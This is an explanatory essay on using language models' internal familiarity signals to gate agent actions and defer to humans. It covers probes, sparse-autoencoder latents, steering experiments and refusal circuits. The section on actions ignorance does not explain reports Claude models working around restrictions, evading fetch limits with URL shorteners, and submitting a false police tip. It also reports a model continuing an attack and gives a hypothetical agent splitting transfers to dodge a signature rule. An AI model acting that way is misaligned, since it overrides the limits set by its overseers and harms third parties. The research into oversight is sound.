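# Using a language model's internal sense of unfamiliarity to decide when it should defer

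## What would it mean to gate an action on unfamiliarity?

Gating an action on unfamiliarity means checking, just before a language model does something consequential, whether a signal inside the model indicates that the subject is unfamiliar to it. If so, the system holds the action back and passes the decision to a person, a stronger model or another source of information. Researchers call this handoff deferral. A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it answers questions in much the same tone whether that text covered the subject well or not at all. But some quantities inside the network can take one range of values for names that were common in training and another for names that were absent. Any such quantity is a familiarity signal that the gate can use.

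A gate like this can prevent harm only if the model has an internal signal of unfamiliarity, the signal tracks the mistakes that matter and not just rare names, it can be read before the model acts, and whoever takes over does better than the model would have. Most experiments test one of these conditions at a time, so a strong result about the signal may not show whether a gate would have prevented any harm.

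The actions here are those of an agent, a language model that calls tools in a loop. The surrounding software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a payment service. The model writes a call to one of them, the software runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model writes the next call. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, represent such a run as a starting state followed by alternating actions and observations. They argue that agents make mistakes early, confidently and irreversibly, so a confidence score on the final answer comes too late.

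Suppose a language model works as an accounts agent at a manufacturing firm, where it can read email, search the supplier ledger and send bank transfers. A manager forwards it an invoice for £48,000 from a supplier, Brennick Castings, and writes "please pay this". The name Brennick Castings never appeared in the model's training text. An unnecessary ledger search does almost no harm. The transfer is a high-stakes action because a mistake would be expensive and the bank may not be able to recover the money. The case is hard because most invoices of this kind are genuine.

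### Reading a model's activations

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. Activations are the numbers the model computes for a given token at a given layer. Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. At the last token of "Brennick Castings", the residual stream contains whatever information the layers so far have added about that name.

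The simplest way to get a score from this vector is to train a probe, a small classifier, on labeled activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. If a probe can separate known from unknown names that were not in its training data, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without labels. It is a second network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few learned directions:

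x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each d is a direction, called a latent or a feature; each a is that direction's strength on this input; and b is a constant. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the number of latents with a strength above zero, so only a few out of thousands are active at once. People can often work out what a latent represents by looking at the inputs that activate it. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found latents for known and for unknown names in this way.

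Researchers use steering to test whether a direction affects a model's output. They add a multiple of the direction to the residual stream (x + αd), or remove the direction, and compare the outputs. If adding an "unknown name" direction makes a model decline questions about a famous athlete, the direction has a causal role in declining.

### Scores and error rates

Suppose the accounts agent prepares ten payments, four of which should not go out. Some unfamiliarity score gives the four bad payments 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the six good ones 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. (These are made-up numbers.)

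The usual summary of such a score is its AUROC, the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one. Here the bad payment scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs of a bad and a good payment, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

To act on the score, someone has to choose a threshold. An alarm at 0.55 and above flags three of the four bad payments (a 75% detection rate) and one of the six good ones (a 17% false alarm rate). An alarm at 0.25 and above flags all four bad payments and half of the good ones. The AUROC is the same for both thresholds because it measures only how well the score ranks bad payments above good ones. It also doesn't depend on how common bad payments are. If one payment in a thousand is bad, a 17% false alarm rate means well over a hundred false alarms for each real one, so setting the threshold is a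 separate problem from getting a good AUROC.

Semantic entropy is an alternative score that doesn't require access to activations. It measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers to the same question vary. Lin and colleagues give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which are different strings but count as one meaning. The answers are grouped by meaning, and the entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each group's share of the answers. If the question is where Brennick Castings has its registered office, and five of ten sampled answers are Leeds, three are Bristol and two are Hull, the entropy is about 1.49 bits. If all ten are Leeds, the entropy is zero, even if the office is in Cardiff.

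This is awkward to apply to actions. Two transfers whose account numbers differ by one digit are nearly identical as text but pay different people. Lin and colleagues write that sentences are equivalent if they mean the same thing, while equivalence between actions also depends on their consequences.

### The parts of a gate

A gate has four parts: a score s, a threshold t, a set C of covered actions, and a fallback F. When the agent proposes action a after history h, the rule is:

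if a is in C and s(h, a) ≥ t, do F instead of a.

The score could be any of the quantities above, or a novelty score, which measures how far an activation lies from a reference set of ordinary activations. Someone also has to choose which token to read it at. The last token of the supplier's name and the last token before the transfer call are both reasonable choices, and they may well give different results.

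The choice of which actions to cover matters. If it includes ledger searches, every search for an obscure supplier sets off an alarm, even though searching is how the agent would learn about the supplier. For the accounts agent, a sensible set is bank transfers, perhaps above some amount, and changes to suppliers' bank details.

The fallback might be a ledger lookup, a call to the supplier on a number already on file, or a clerk's approval. It has to improve on what the agent would have done alone; a clerk who approves everything only adds delay. Lin and colleagues treat this improvement as a separate quantity, the intervention advantage, which is how much better things go if someone steps in now than if the agent carries on. A run can be very likely to fail and still have no intervention advantage if nobody available could rescue it. Stopping halfway can also leave the books wrong, for example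 if the agent has already marked the invoice as paid when the gate holds the transfer.

Similar gates already exist. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors in real time for a model trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When the classifier flags an action, the system blocks it before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This classifier detects escape attempts rather than unfamiliarity, but a gate based on unfamiliarity would need to act at the same point, after the model proposes an action and before the action runs.

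### Five senses of "unfamiliar"

People use "unfamiliar" for at least five different conditions. They call for different scores and, more importantly, for different fallbacks.

| What is unfamiliar | In the invoice case | What could settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A name | The model has never come across Brennick Castings | The supplier ledger |
| A fact about a known name | The invoice is from a national phone company, and the model does not know its bank details | The ledger, or a call to a number on file |
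| Something later than the training data | The supplier merged with a rival last month | A current company register |
| A situation unlike the training or deployment record | The invoice asks for eight transfers to personal accounts | Someone with authority to investigate |
| What the instruction refers to | Brennick sent two invoices in March, and the manager wrote "pay the March one" | The manager |

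Researchers have studied unknown names more closely than any other kind of unfamiliarity inside language models. In the invoice case, an unknown name is weak evidence of danger because small suppliers are obscure. The firm may have paid Brennick every month for ten years without the name ever appearing in the model's training data. A simple ledger check would show whether Brennick is a first-time payee, without using a neural network. A signal for unknown names is more useful where no such record exists.

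When the model knows the name but not the fact, the risk is instead that the gate won't defer when it should. A fraudster has good reason to use a widely recognised name on an invoice and change only the account number. Every name on that invoice is familiar, so a gate that scores names would probably let it through. Here the gate needs an estimate of factual reliability, meaning how often the model's answer is right, rather than a measure of whether the model recognises the subject.

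Events after the end of training can seem either unfamiliar or familiar to a model. Ferrando and colleagues tested their latents on 283 song titles released after the models' knowledge cutoff. The unknown-name latents were active more often on these titles, and the known-name latents less often, although the researchers acknowledge that some titles may have overlapped with the training text. This is evidence only that a signal exists. The test also covered only new titles, whereas a merger or a changed tax rate may not introduce a new name. In that case, the old name still looks familiar even though the model's facts about it are out of date.

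Whether a situation is unlike the record depends on which record is used. The training text surely contains many descriptions of invoices split across personal accounts, a good number of them in articles about fraud, but this agent may have made three thousand payments without one such request. The situation would then be ordinary compared with the training text and unique in the agent's deployment. A novelty score depends on a reference set, so whoever picks that set decides which of these two comparisons the gate will act on.

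An ambiguous instruction hardly belongs on the list, except that it also produces hesitant, scattered outputs. Statisticians separate noise or ambiguity in the task itself, which they call aleatoric uncertainty, from missing knowledge, which they call epistemic. In the Bayesian version, which averages over many candidate models θ, the split is exact:

total entropy of the prediction = average entropy within each model + I(y; θ | x)

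The last term measures how much the candidate models disagree, which represents missing knowledge. A deployed language model is a single set of weights. If we treat it as the only candidate, there is no disagreement, so the last term is zero and all the uncertainty counts as noise in the task, even when the real cause is missing knowledge. We therefore can't rely on the spread of one model's outputs to distinguish "which invoice?" from "which bank account?". This is one reason to look at the model's internal states. Lin and colleagues point to work in which small probes on hidden states separated questions that nobody could answer from questions that a larger model could answer.

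They pair ambiguity with asking for clarification, and missing or outdated knowledge with retrieval or deferral. They warn that a single number mixing the two cannot be used to choose the right response. A gate that sends every flagged request to a stronger model would handle the two March invoices badly, because the stronger model has no more information about which one the manager meant.

### Actions that ignorance does not explain

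An agent can also do the wrong thing in a familiar situation. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have submitted, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to evade the limits of its own fetch tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. We therefore can't use it to estimate how common the behaviour is.

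Anthropic classes most of these cases as "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task as given (quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). To get around a fetch limit with a URL shortener, a model needs some representation of the limit and of what shorteners do. Such an episode need not involve an unknown name or missing fact, so a familiarity gate might not have fired. This is an inference from the behaviour, and activation readings from those runs could show that it is wrong.

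The false police tip is the strongest case for gating on unfamiliarity. Fortune reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders, where the model filled in the form to indicate that it might have information. The site's records marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. A murder tip form is presumably rare in such a job, so a novelty score might have risen. But a list of actions that always need approval would have caught the tip whatever the score, because a model inventing practice tasks should not be sending forms to the police.

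Anthropic's immediate response was less selective than gating on any score would be. According to Rijo, it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour.

A month earlier, in its assessment of more serious incidents from cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic described a test in which its researchers edited the record of one run to make it more obvious that the target was real rather than simulated. The model, Claude Mythos 5, acknowledged that real harm was now more likely but continued the attack. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to carry out a cyberattack. Still, the result is a reason to put the gate in the software around the model rather than rely on the model to act on its own signal.

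The accounts agent could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the payment tool blocks any transfer above £25,000 without a second signature, and the agent responds by sending Brennick two transfers of £24,000. By now the supplier has been confirmed against the ledger, the account number is correct, and the rule is clear from the error message. An unfamiliarity score would have nothing to detect, except perhaps that this agent has never split a payment before.

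## How does a language model represent whether it knows a name?

Names are the easiest place to look for a familiarity signal, because an experimenter can ask a model about thousands of them and check its answers. Ferrando and colleagues did this with three small open models (two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B) and found features that respond to whether the model knows a name. Researchers at Anthropic then traced how similar features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, lead it to answer or decline a question. Later experiments confirm that a gate could read such a signal, but it is less clear how much the model itself depends on it.

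### Finding the latents

Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They had the model complete sentences about several attributes of each one, such as a film's director or a city's population. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest.

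These labels depend on what the model can recall, so a real but obscure player counts as unknown, just as an invented one would. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reuses these latents in a method for making a model forget things. Its unknown set instead consists of invented, computer-generated names such as "Jaime Vasquez".

Labels based on recall are still rough, because a model can guess a song's genre from its title, or know a player well but fail to recall his birthplace. The dataset also leaves out names between known and unknown, which matters more for a gate that decides when to defer. A supplier that appeared two or three times in the training text might well be one of these names, and we can't tell from this dataset how the signal behaves on them.

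The researchers read the residual stream at the last token of each name. This is a sensible place to look because heads in the early layers of Gemma 2 merge the parts of a name into its last token, so the vector at "Jordan" already reflects "Michael Jordan". These attention heads are the components of the model that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones.

To find the useful SAE latents at that token, Ferrando and colleagues gave each one a separation score:

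s = (share of known names on which the latent is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active)

The score for a known-name latent is the fraction of known names that activate it minus the fraction of unknown names that do. A latent that is active on 80% of known names and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.7, and a latent that is active equally often on both scores zero. For unknown-name latents, the subtraction is reversed.

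A high score could come from a latent about one subject, such as famous basketball players. The researchers therefore calculated the score separately for each type of name and ranked every latent by its worst result:

chosen latent = the one with the largest min(s_players, s_films, s_cities, s_songs)

In a made-up example, a latent that scores 0.9 on players and 0.1 on songs would rank below one that scores 0.5 on everything. Latents active on more than 2% of random tokens from ordinary text were also excluded, since they would hardly be specific to names.

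In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best scores rise through the early layers, peak near layer 9 and then level off. The highest-scoring latents are sensitive to small changes in a name. The known-name latent is active on "12 Angry Men" and the unknown-name latent on "20 Angry Men". Misspelling Michael Jordan as "Michael Joordan" also activates the unknown-name latent. When Gemma 2 2B was tested on 283 titles of songs released after the training cutoff, the known-name latent was active on only 6%, as expected, but the unknown-name latent was active on only 53%.

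Ferrando and colleagues checked whether these latents only register surprising text, which was possible because "Submarine" is fairly predictable after "Yellow" but not after "Turquoise". In a large sample of web text, they found almost no correlation between a latent's activation and the probability the model had given the token. The correlation was 0.067 for the known-name latent in Gemma 2 2B and zero for the unknown-name latent.

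This check is weaker than those figures suggest. Each latent is active on only about one token in 200, and such a rare signal can't correlate strongly with a quantity that varies at every token. Even if the known-name latent were active only on tokens one standard deviation more predictable than average, the correlation would be about 0.08. The researchers also found that the tokens that activate the unknown-name latent are somewhat less predictable than most, so some of the signal may just reflect that unpredictability.

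*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested how well the two Gemma 2 2B latents separate known from unknown names, using 800 names that played no part in choosing the latents. The known-name latent had an AUROC of 0.874 and the unknown-name latent 0.745. Given one known and one unknown name, the unknown-name latent by itself therefore ranks them in the wrong order about one time in four.

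### Steering the model into refusing

To test whether the latents affect what a model writes, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names and counted how often it refused for lack of information rather than for safety reasons. The unmodified model refused some of them. Adding the unknown-name direction at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's instruction raised refusals to almost 100%. Adding the known-name direction lowered them slightly. In one example, the model normally declined a question about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, but invented an answer once the researchers strengthened the known-name latent.

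They also removed the unknown-name direction altogether. A model writes to its residual stream through weight matrices, and the researchers edited every one of them:

W_new = W − W dᵀd

Here d is the direction as a row vector of length 1. After the edit, no part of the model could write along d, and refusals fell sharply.

The SAEs that produced these latents were trained on the base model, which had only learned to continue text. Developers teach a model to refuse later, when they train it as a chat model. The base model seems to have already had a direction for unknown names, and the model seems to have learned to use it for refusing during the later training.

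The unknown-name direction also interferes with recall. In the later layers of Gemma 2 2B, some attention heads retrieve attributes associated with a name. Two of them, in layers 18 and 20, carry information such as "NBA" and "Clippers" from the end of the name "Kawhi Leonard" to the point where the answer begins. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced their attention to the name, even when the name was known, and adding the known-name direction increased it. A model that treats a name as unfamiliar may therefore be less able to retrieve the information it has about that name.

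The effects were generally weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Ferrando and colleagues compared the drop in attention with the effect of steering with ten random latents. In Gemma 2 2B, the top unknown-name latent lowered attention significantly more than nine of the ten. In Gemma 2 9B, the top latent beat only one, although the second-ranked latent beat nine. In Llama, the top latent beat all ten, but steering with the known-name latent did not reduce refusals.

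Gemma was also poor at reporting its unfamiliarity. When the researchers asked whether it was sure it knew a particular player or song, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering shifted the balance between "yes" and "no" only slightly. If the accounts agent had the same bias, it could answer "yes" when asked whether it knows Brennick Castings, even if its activations indicated that the name was unfamiliar.

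### How much do refusals depend on these latents?

Ferrando and colleagues steered the model very strongly in these experiments, adding between 400 and 550 units of the direction, about twice the length of the residual stream vector. In their examples, the output became erratic at high strengths. When asked where a player called Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model made up an answer, Berlin. At strengths from 200 to 400, it declined to answer. At 500 it described him as a professional soccer player, and at 1,200 its reply began with a fragment of a word.

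Che and Li repeated the steering on 400 questions, at a strength of 400. Refusals rose from 33% to 79%, a large effect but smaller than the original one. Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Che and Li used a language model to classify the replies, while the original method, which searches for set phrases, would have counted 92% of the same replies as refusals.

Che and Li then tested whether the latent has this effect at the values it normally takes. On questions about unknown names, its score (before the SAE cuts low values to zero) had a median of about 5 and never went above 32, while the steering pushes it to about 118. When they set it to 15.5, near the top of its usual range, at the last token of the name, refusals rose from 37% to 38.5%, which could easily be chance. Setting it to 118 there raised refusals to 49%. That is still well below 79%, so much of the original effect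 probably came from also steering the tokens after the name.

Copying values between questions gave a similar result. Che and Li matched 148 questions about known names with similar questions about unknown names. The model refused the unknown-name questions 28 percentage points more often. Copying the unknown-name latent's value from each unknown-name question into its partner reproduced 12% of that difference. Copying the known-name latent's value reproduced 5%, and neither effect was distinguishable from zero.

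The known-name latent also did badly when Che and Li tested its effect on accuracy. They used 500 pairs of common and rare names for the same thing, such as Battlefield Play4Free and BFP4F for a video game. The model answered about 11 percentage points more questions correctly with the common name. Copying the entire residual stream vector from the common name to the rare one recovered nearly all of that gain, but copying only the known-name latent recovered none. The vector at the end of a name does carry what the model knows, but this latent seems only to track that knowledge.

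A direction that isn't tied to one latent can work better. Che and Li took the difference between the average activations for known and unknown names and repeated the swap with that direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the swap reproduced 89% of the difference in refusals, but the reverse swap, which should turn refusals into answers, removed only 7%. In Gemma 2 2B, the first swap reproduced 27% and the reverse swap removed 61%. Llama may hold the same information in several places, so the remaining copies could still produce a refusal after one is overwritten.

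*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider gap between detecting the signal and using it to control a model. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B perfectly separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones (AUROC 1.000). The invented names, such as the country of Norlandia, were easy to detect, and the length of the name's input vector alone, before any layer had processed it, gave 83% accuracy. But a single attention head also separated obscure real names from common ones with an AUROC of 0.993, which is harder to explain by how the names look.

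When Galeone and colleagues steered the model by adding the direction between the two groups' average activations, it made up more answers, even though this direction also separates the groups perfectly. Amplifying an SAE feature for unrecognised names by up to 50 times left refusals unchanged. The researchers also measured the cosine between a direction that detects invented names and one that produces refusals, where 1 would mean the directions are identical and 0 that they are perpendicular. It was 0.12 in this model and between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models with 1 to 9 billion weights. The figure for Gemma 2 2B was practically the same before chat training, so the separation seems to arise during the original training on text.

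The largest of these replications used Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model with 27 billion weights. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found the strongest signal in the middle layers, as in Gemma. The best single latent had an AUROC of 0.814 and a linear probe 0.887, a difference small enough to be chance. Steering with one latent did not improve the model's choice of when to refuse. Removing 200 features had a clear effect, but a harmful one: wrong answers about known names rose from 62% to 77%, and right answers fell from 8% to zero. (A rate of 8% is strikingly low for names that count as known, so the exact figures may say more about the test questions than about the model.)

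These results should discourage developers who hoped to stop made-up answers by turning up one latent. They weaken the case for a gate outside the model much less, because the gate's score has to be accurate but doesn't need to play a causal role in the model's own refusals. On Qwen, an ordinary probe was at least as accurate as the best latent.

### A refusal that is on by default

The Gemma experiments leave open what starts a refusal. In March 2025, the Anthropic researchers described how this works in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines every question by default, and recognising the subject switches the refusal off, so the refusal doesn't depend on first detecting an unfamiliar name.

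The researchers used a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reproduces what a model's layers compute using a small number of interpretable features. This let them draw an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features raised or lowered others as the model computed the next word.

The main example in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" is Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to Haiku. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Haiku continued with pickleball. This is reasonable for a text predictor, since some sport nearly always follows those words. When a user asks in a chat which sport he plays, Haiku apologises and replies that it can't find a definite record of him.

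The graph for the chat contains two competing paths. Features related to sport push towards naming a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features pushes more strongly towards an apology, which the model gives. The "can't answer" features get input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant, so the push to decline does not depend on who Batkin is. A group of "unknown name" features strengthens this push and also appears to be on by default whenever a name comes up, because it responds to the tokens of the name and to a general feature for first names.

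The name "Michael Jordan" activates features specific to him, which activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, so little opposes the path towards naming a sport, and Haiku answers "basketball."

A rough formula for this arrangement is:

c = max(0, b + u − k)

Here c is the strength of the "can't answer" features, b is the constant push from the chat format, u is the push from the "unknown name" features, and k is the suppression from recognition. The formula is a simplification, and the numbers below are made up. Suppose b is 2. For Batkin, u might be 1 and k might be 0, so c is 3 and Haiku declines. For Jordan, u might be 0 and k might be 6, so c is 0 and Haiku answers.

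The researchers tested the circuit by changing features directly. When they switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, and once chess. When they suppressed the same features for Jordan, Haiku sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". They saw much the same mechanism when they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. The "known answer" features stayed off and Haiku declined. Activating those features more strongly made Haiku more readily make something up.

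Switching on the "unknown name" features during the question about Jordan unexpectedly failed to make Haiku refuse. The formula offers one possible explanation, since raising u from 0 to 1 leaves c at zero when k is 6. To get interesting effects, the researchers also had to push features far beyond their activity on the original prompts, which they took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. Che and Li found that the Gemma steering also relied on pushing features too far. Unlike in Haiku, adding the unknown-name direction in Gemma 2 2B did make the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player.

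### Is the default general?

Chat training seems to create the default refusal. The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* describes a small experiment that repeats the Batkin and Jordan prompts with the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which had no such default. The model's top guess for Batkin was golf, at 12%. Boosting the 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin raised the probability of basketball from 3.4% to 12.5% and made it the top guess.

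The same experiment did not find a compact recognition circuit. Removing all 4,697 features from the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" by 30 percentage points, and removing the same number of randomly chosen features lowered it by about as much. The circuit in Haiku may be more compact because Haiku is a different model, or because the Anthropic researchers used a different kind of transcoder.

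Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, give more reason to doubt that all chat models lean towards refusing. They examined ten of them, with 3 to 14 billion weights, from five families. Their questions were unanswerable for reasons other than an unknown name: some have no definite answer, and others come with a text that lacks the necessary information. For each question they took the model's scores for its possible first words and calculated:

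Δ = (score of the likeliest answering word) − (score of the likeliest abstaining word)

A positive Δ means the model is about to answer. The components that raise Δ tended to act in earlier layers than those that lower it, which were often too weak to change the outcome. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

This is almost the opposite of what happens in Haiku, where the push to decline is there from the start. The choice of questions may explain some of the difference. An unanswerable question can contain many familiar names, and in a circuit like Haiku's those names would switch off the refusal early. The two teams also used different methods on different models, so both descriptions could be right for the models studied.

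In one respect the results agree. When Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the output of the answering components by ten, unnecessary refusals almost disappeared. Multiplying the output of the abstaining components left most of the unsupported answers in place, even at a factor of 1,000. In Haiku as well, the researchers found it easier to turn a refusal into an answer than an answer into a refusal. (Gemma 2 2B, under Ferrando and colleagues' steering, went the other way.)

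A model's response to an unknown name also depends on what the user asks about it. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tests four chat models on 15 relations with invented subjects, so the correct response is always to refuse. The models made up answers much more often for some relations than for others, and most often for linear relations, where roughly the same transformation takes a model from any subject to its answer. Such a transformation produces a plausible answer even for an unknown name. The correlation between the rate of made-up answers and a measure of linearity ranged from 0.58 to 0.84.

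Suppose a user writes the name Brennick Castings and then asks a question about it. The model may decline one question and confidently invent an answer to another. But the activations at "Castings" are the same whatever the question is, because each token's activations depend only on the text up to that point. This is a reason for a gate to read activations instead of waiting for the model to refuse.

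### Reading recognition at the gate

If unfamiliarity is the default state, its clearest sign may be the absence of recognition. A gate could flag a name when the known-name latent is inactive at the end of the name, rather than when the unknown-name latent activates. Ferrando and colleagues report figures for new songs that allow a first comparison of the two rules.

| Model | New titles with the unknown-name latent active | New titles with the known-name latent silent |
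| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 94% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 87% |

Watching for the known-name latent to be silent would have caught more of the new titles in all three models. Che and Li's AUROCs for Gemma 2 2B also favour this latent. But the song test includes no familiar songs, so it measures detection rates and not false alarm rates. A latent that was silent on nearly every name, familiar or not, would score well in the right-hand column but be useless for telling new names from familiar ones.

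The rule also makes sense only at certain tokens. The known-name latent is inactive on more than 99% of ordinary text, so a gate that checked it everywhere would flag almost every word. For the accounts agent, the software would have to find the payee's name in the proposed transfer and read the score at "Castings", because the name is still incomplete at "Brennick".

A default of unfamiliarity is attractive for safety because it covers names that nobody thought to test. If a fraudster registers a company whose name is one letter away from a large supplier's, the altered name might fail to trigger recognition, as "Michael Joordan" did, but one example in a small model is weak evidence. The default also doesn't help when a familiar name switches off the refusal and the model lacks the fact, as when Haiku credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write. Ferrando and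 colleagues used a separate latent to predict wrong answers.

The "can't answer" features themselves look like a poor choice of score for an agent. They push towards an apology at the start of a reply, but an agent making a bank transfer fills in fields instead of writing a reply. Haiku's pickleball answer suggests that the refusal can disappear without the chat format. The experiments described here used questions and unfinished sentences, and none tested a model filling in a payee's name. The recognition latents, however, were still readable after one change of format. Ferrando and colleagues found them in the base model, and Che and Li could still read them in the chat version.

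## Does recognising a name mean the model has the facts right?

When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, it answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". This is a famous paper in Karpathy's field, deep learning, but he didn't write it. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features that respond to Michael Jordan were also active for Karpathy, but more weakly. These features suppress the "can't answer" features that make Haiku decline by default, so Haiku made a plausible guess instead of declining.

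The researchers checked this explanation by suppressing the recognition features. The "unknown name" and "can't answer" features became more active, and with strong enough suppression Haiku declined to answer, so recognising Karpathy's name had kept it from declining. The circuit may only be estimating what Haiku is likely to know, based on the names in the question. A gate that scored how familiar the name is would make the same mistake, because Karpathy is familiar to the model.

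This is a single case. To find out how often familiarity with a name fails to predict factual reliability, someone has to measure both on the same names.

### Familiarity in four Polish models

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, did this with four chat models from the Polish Bielik family, which have 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion weights. For each of four domains (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), Brzezinka used 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones, and 42 invented ones like "Roman Lewandowicz", which resembles the name of the footballer Robert Lewandowski. Brzezinka asked the models who or what each name was, told them to answer in one sentence, and recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything.

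The idea was that recalling something might activate a few neurons strongly, while making something up might spread the activity over many. Neurons here are the numbers that a layer computes internally before it adds its result to the residual stream. If a₁, a₂, … are the neurons' activations in one layer, each neuron's share of the total is:

pᵢ = aᵢ² / (a₁² + a₂² + …)

Brzezinka calculated two measures of concentration from these shares:

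inverse participation ratio = Σ pᵢ²

spectral entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Concentrated activity means a high ratio and a low entropy. If four neurons are equally active, each has a share of 0.25, so the ratio is 0.25 and the entropy is 1.39. If only one of the four is active, the ratio is 1 and the entropy is 0. A few neurons have very large values whatever the input, so Brzezinka first lowered every value above the 99th percentile to that level. With other cut-offs, the smallest model's best AUROC on athletes fell from 0.94 to between 0.89 and 0.91.

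In every domain and at every model size, the better of the two measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. A linear probe reached 0.99 to 1.00. Each score comes from the best-performing layer, which inflates it, but not by enough to matter. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels and repeated the whole search, 95% of the shuffles scored below about 0.74.

The concentration measures need no training, which would be convenient for a gate. A developer would still need some labeled names to choose the layer and to check whether unfamiliar names score high or low there, because the reported AUROCs count a separation in either direction. When Brzezinka chose the layer on half of the athletes and tested it on the other half, the AUROC was still 0.93 to 0.97.

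Invented names could be easy to detect just because they look odd. Name length in tokens alone separated invented from famous athletes with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.68. Brzezinka therefore also compared famous athletes with obscure real ones. The AUROC was 0.97 to 1.00, so odd-looking names can't explain most of the result. The measures separated obscure from invented athletes less well (0.70 to 0.82). Since the models had almost no information about either group, part of the signal probably comes from how a name looks. This matters little for deferral, because obscure and invented names should both go to a lookup.

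The wording of the prompt had a larger effect. A probe trained on one domain usually worked on the others, with average AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99. The worst results came from probes trained on cities, one of which scored only 0.64 on athletes. The city prompts asked "What is …?" and the others "Who is …?", so Brzezinka tried "What do you know about …?" for both cities and writers. Probes trained on writers then worked almost perfectly on cities, but in the two larger models, probes trained on cities still reached only about 0.82 on writers. If a small change in a question can matter this much, a developer should not assume that a probe trained on questions will work on the payee field of a bank transfer.

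### Correct answers about famous athletes

Brzezinka also checked the accuracy of what the models wrote about the athletes. Each model answered five times about each famous athlete, and a stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.8, graded the answers. An athlete counted as fully correct only if all five answers passed. Under strict grading, an answer failed if it contained any factual error. Lenient grading allowed omissions, but the model still had to get the athlete's identity and sport right and not invent any major achievement.

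| Model size (billions of weights) | AUROC, famous vs invented athletes | Fully correct of 42, strict | Fully correct of 42, lenient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.946 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 | 0.984 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 | 0.957 | 10 | 24 |
| 11 | 0.972 | 19 | 33 |

The familiarity signal was about as strong in the smallest model as in the largest, but the number of athletes described without errors rose steeply with model size. These counts are somewhat too low because the grader also failed some answers that had reached the length limit. The small models mostly identified the athletes correctly but then invented honours for them, such as a world championship for Lewandowski.

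A gate that detected familiarity perfectly in the largest model would hold back all 84 obscure and invented athletes and let the 42 famous ones through. The model would still get at least one of the five answers wrong for 23 of those 42 athletes, or for nine of them under lenient grading.

Brzezinka looked for a signal that separates right from wrong answers within the famous group and found no reliable one. In the largest model, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.93, but the group with wrong answers contained only nine athletes. In the smallest model, with the grading threshold that split the athletes most evenly, the probe scored 0.58, less than Brzezinka got from a random shuffle of the labels. The concentration measures also gave inconsistent results. With only 42 athletes, these tests could easily have missed a moderately good signal.

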